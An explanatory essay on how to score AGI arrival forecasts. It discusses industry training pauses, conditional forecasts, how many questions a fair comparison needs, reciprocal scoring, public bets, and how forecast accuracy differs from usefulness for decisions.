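AI companies delayed some of their own work in 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Government action or a war that cut off the supply of chips could cause much longer delays.

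Delays like these make some forecasts hard to test. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose such a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, but governments stop all large training runs at the start of 2028 and AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030. The forecast assumed no stop, and nobody can observe what would have happened from 2028 to 2030 without one. A grader can penalize the forecaster for the probability placed on the years before the stop, but not for the probability placed on later years.

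This defence is legitimate, but it would be easy to abuse. Even if each week of a pause delayed AGI by a full week, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would explain only two weeks of a two-year miss. The whole industry didn't stop either, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release.

The organisers should define in advance what counts as a pause in AI development. They might count only a legal or agreed stop on the largest training runs at every leading company, and name someone to decide when it starts and ends. They would then extend the forecasts' deadlines by the length of the pause. After a six-month pause, a forecast for the end of 2030 would come due in the middle of 2031.

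If a forecast doesn't specify whether its dates allow for deliberate slowdowns, people will argue about it after the dates have passed, when they know which answer suits them. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts have this problem. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. If there is a long pause and the dates from January 2026 pass without AGI, nobody will be able to tell whether the pause excuses the miss.

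Scoring these forecasts only if nobody pauses AI development creates a bias. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes this bias with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths given a mask mandate than without one, even if they are sure that masks save lives. Pauses are similar, because people are most likely to pause AI development when AI seems close to something dangerous.

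Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If nobody interferes, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress. The chance of a long pause is 75% under fast progress and 10% under slow progress. A forecaster who assumes no interference should say

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%

But most of the fast cases end in a pause. Among the cases without a pause, only 22% have fast progress and only 25% reach AGI by 2030. A grader who scored only those cases would conclude that the forecaster's 45% was far too high, even though 45% was the correct probability.

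It is better to ask every forecaster for two probabilities of AGI by each date, one for the real world, including any pauses, and one for a world in which nobody slows AI down. Graders can always score the first, so forecasters can't use a pause to excuse a miss. Someone who gives 47% for the real world and 50% for a world without slowdowns is predicting that pauses will hardly matter. If a pause then delays AGI past that date, graders penalize the 47% in full.

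### How many questions would it take?

The arrival of AGI is a single event, so a comparison also needs questions about other events, and it needs a lot of them. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time. One forecaster says 30% for each of them and a rival says 15%. Each time an event happens, the first forecaster gains ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, on the rival. Each time one doesn't, they lose ln(0.85/0.70), or 0.19. These amounts are in nats, the unit of the log score with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). The average gain per question is

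0.3 × 0.693 − 0.7 × 0.194 ≈ 0.072 nats

Although the first forecaster is exactly right and the second is wrong by a factor of two, it takes about 42 independent questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first. Those odds correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

Luck still matters a great deal after 42 questions. The better forecaster has only about an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and the rival is ahead about one time in seven. A 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 requires about 120 questions. If the rival says 25% instead of 15%, the average number of questions needed to reach 20 to 1 rises from 42 to about 470.

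AI questions need even more, because one fast year can change the answers to many of them at once. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, the results are as informative about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 42 questions are worth about 8, and no number of questions is worth more than 10. Asking forty more questions about 2027 would mostly measure, very precisely, whether forecasters knew that 2027 would be a fast or a slow year. Four questions a year for ten years would be far more informative, but would take ten years. And even this would measure skill on nearer events, which may not carry over to the date of AGI.

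### Scores that pay out early

Reciprocal scoring requires no wait because it doesn't use the outcome. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can award prizes as soon as everyone has answered, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If each forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

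Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who randomly assigned forecasters to it, to an ordinary proper score based on real outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, notes that the experiment differed from reciprocal scoring as organisers would use it in practice, and describes the set-up as much closer to proxy scoring, in which organisers score people against a good estimate of the answer. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, but nobody can observe the right answers to those questions.

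Forecasters can also agree without being right. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know will do the work.

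Forecasters may also leave information out of their answers if the other group doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams to reduce this risk. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%.

Large teams don't help a dissenter who weighs the same information differently, which is the usual situation with AGI. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and expect the other group's median to be 10%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, you expect a penalty of 0.16 for answering honestly and none for answering 10%. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060, so Kokotajlo would have scored better by hiding his view if he had been scored against a panel of people like Lifland. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records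 have no reason to expect bias from each other, but nobody has a record on AGI, and superforecasters badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores in 2022.

Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone understands informed opinion, but it can't show whose timeline is right. It may be more useful for choosing questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* using it to judge which questions are most informative and which explanations are most insightful. A panel could use it to find near-term questions that forecasters with short and long timelines would answer differently.

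Public bets depend on real outcomes, but most concern something other than the arrival of AGI. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, later raised to $500,000, after Musk made claims about AGI that Marcus considered unrealistic. The table compares his offer with two bets that have deadlines.

| Bet | Terms | Status | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor | Whether a machine passes a Turing test by 2029 | Open | Whether AI can pass for human in conversation |
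| Yudkowsky and Caplan | Even odds on whether AI kills everyone by the start of 2030 | Open | Catastrophe, which might not follow even if AGI arrives |
| Marcus's offer to Musk | AGI means passing at least three of five tests | Offered in June 2022 | How sure Marcus was, but not how sure Musk was |

A bet's odds are also weaker evidence of the bettors' beliefs than they seem. Nobody can collect if AI kills everyone, so Caplan had to pay Yudkowsky up front, and Yudkowsky has to pay back double in 2030 if humanity survives. Over twelve or thirteen years, that resembles a loan at 5% to 6% interest a year. Someone who needed the money might accept it without believing that AI was at all likely to kill everyone.

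Prediction markets let traders profit before a question resolves, because they can sell as soon as the price moves. But a trader who sells early makes money by predicting other traders' opinions, so the profit is no better evidence about AGI than a reciprocal score.

### Accuracy and usefulness

The more accurate forecast can lead to the worse decision. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent £20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2030. This is worth doing if the chance of arrival by then is above 5%. If the true chance is 10%, a 3% forecast would wrongly lead the government to do nothing, while a 40% forecast would rightly lead it to prepare. Yet the 3% forecast is more accurate. On average, its log penalty is 0.08 bits worse than that of the true probability, compared with 0.33 bits for the 40% forecast.

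In this example, the government is right to prepare because the £1 billion it spends prevents £2 billion of damage on average. But there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2030, in which case the spending will look like a waste and the 3% forecaster will have the better score. A late arrival therefore doesn't show that people who prepared for an early one were foolish.

Slow projects can be worth continuing despite a small chance that AGI arrives early. If a training programme takes five years to produce benefits, and there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives first and makes it worthless, the programme keeps 80% of its expected value and may still be the best option available.

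How much an error matters depends on the decision. Taggart and colleagues give the example of an engineer who replaces a part only if the median forecast of its failure is no more than four years away. The engineer makes the right choice with a forecast of ten years for a part that lasts five, but the wrong one with a forecast of four and a half years for a part that lasts three and a half, even though the second forecast is much closer. Taggart and colleagues also point out that a score calculated up to a cut-off doesn't measure accuracy for decisions about later dates. A result at the end of 2030 could help a government choose whose advice to follow on emergency plans for the next few years, but it would be little help in choosing whose forecasts to use for pensions in the 2050s.
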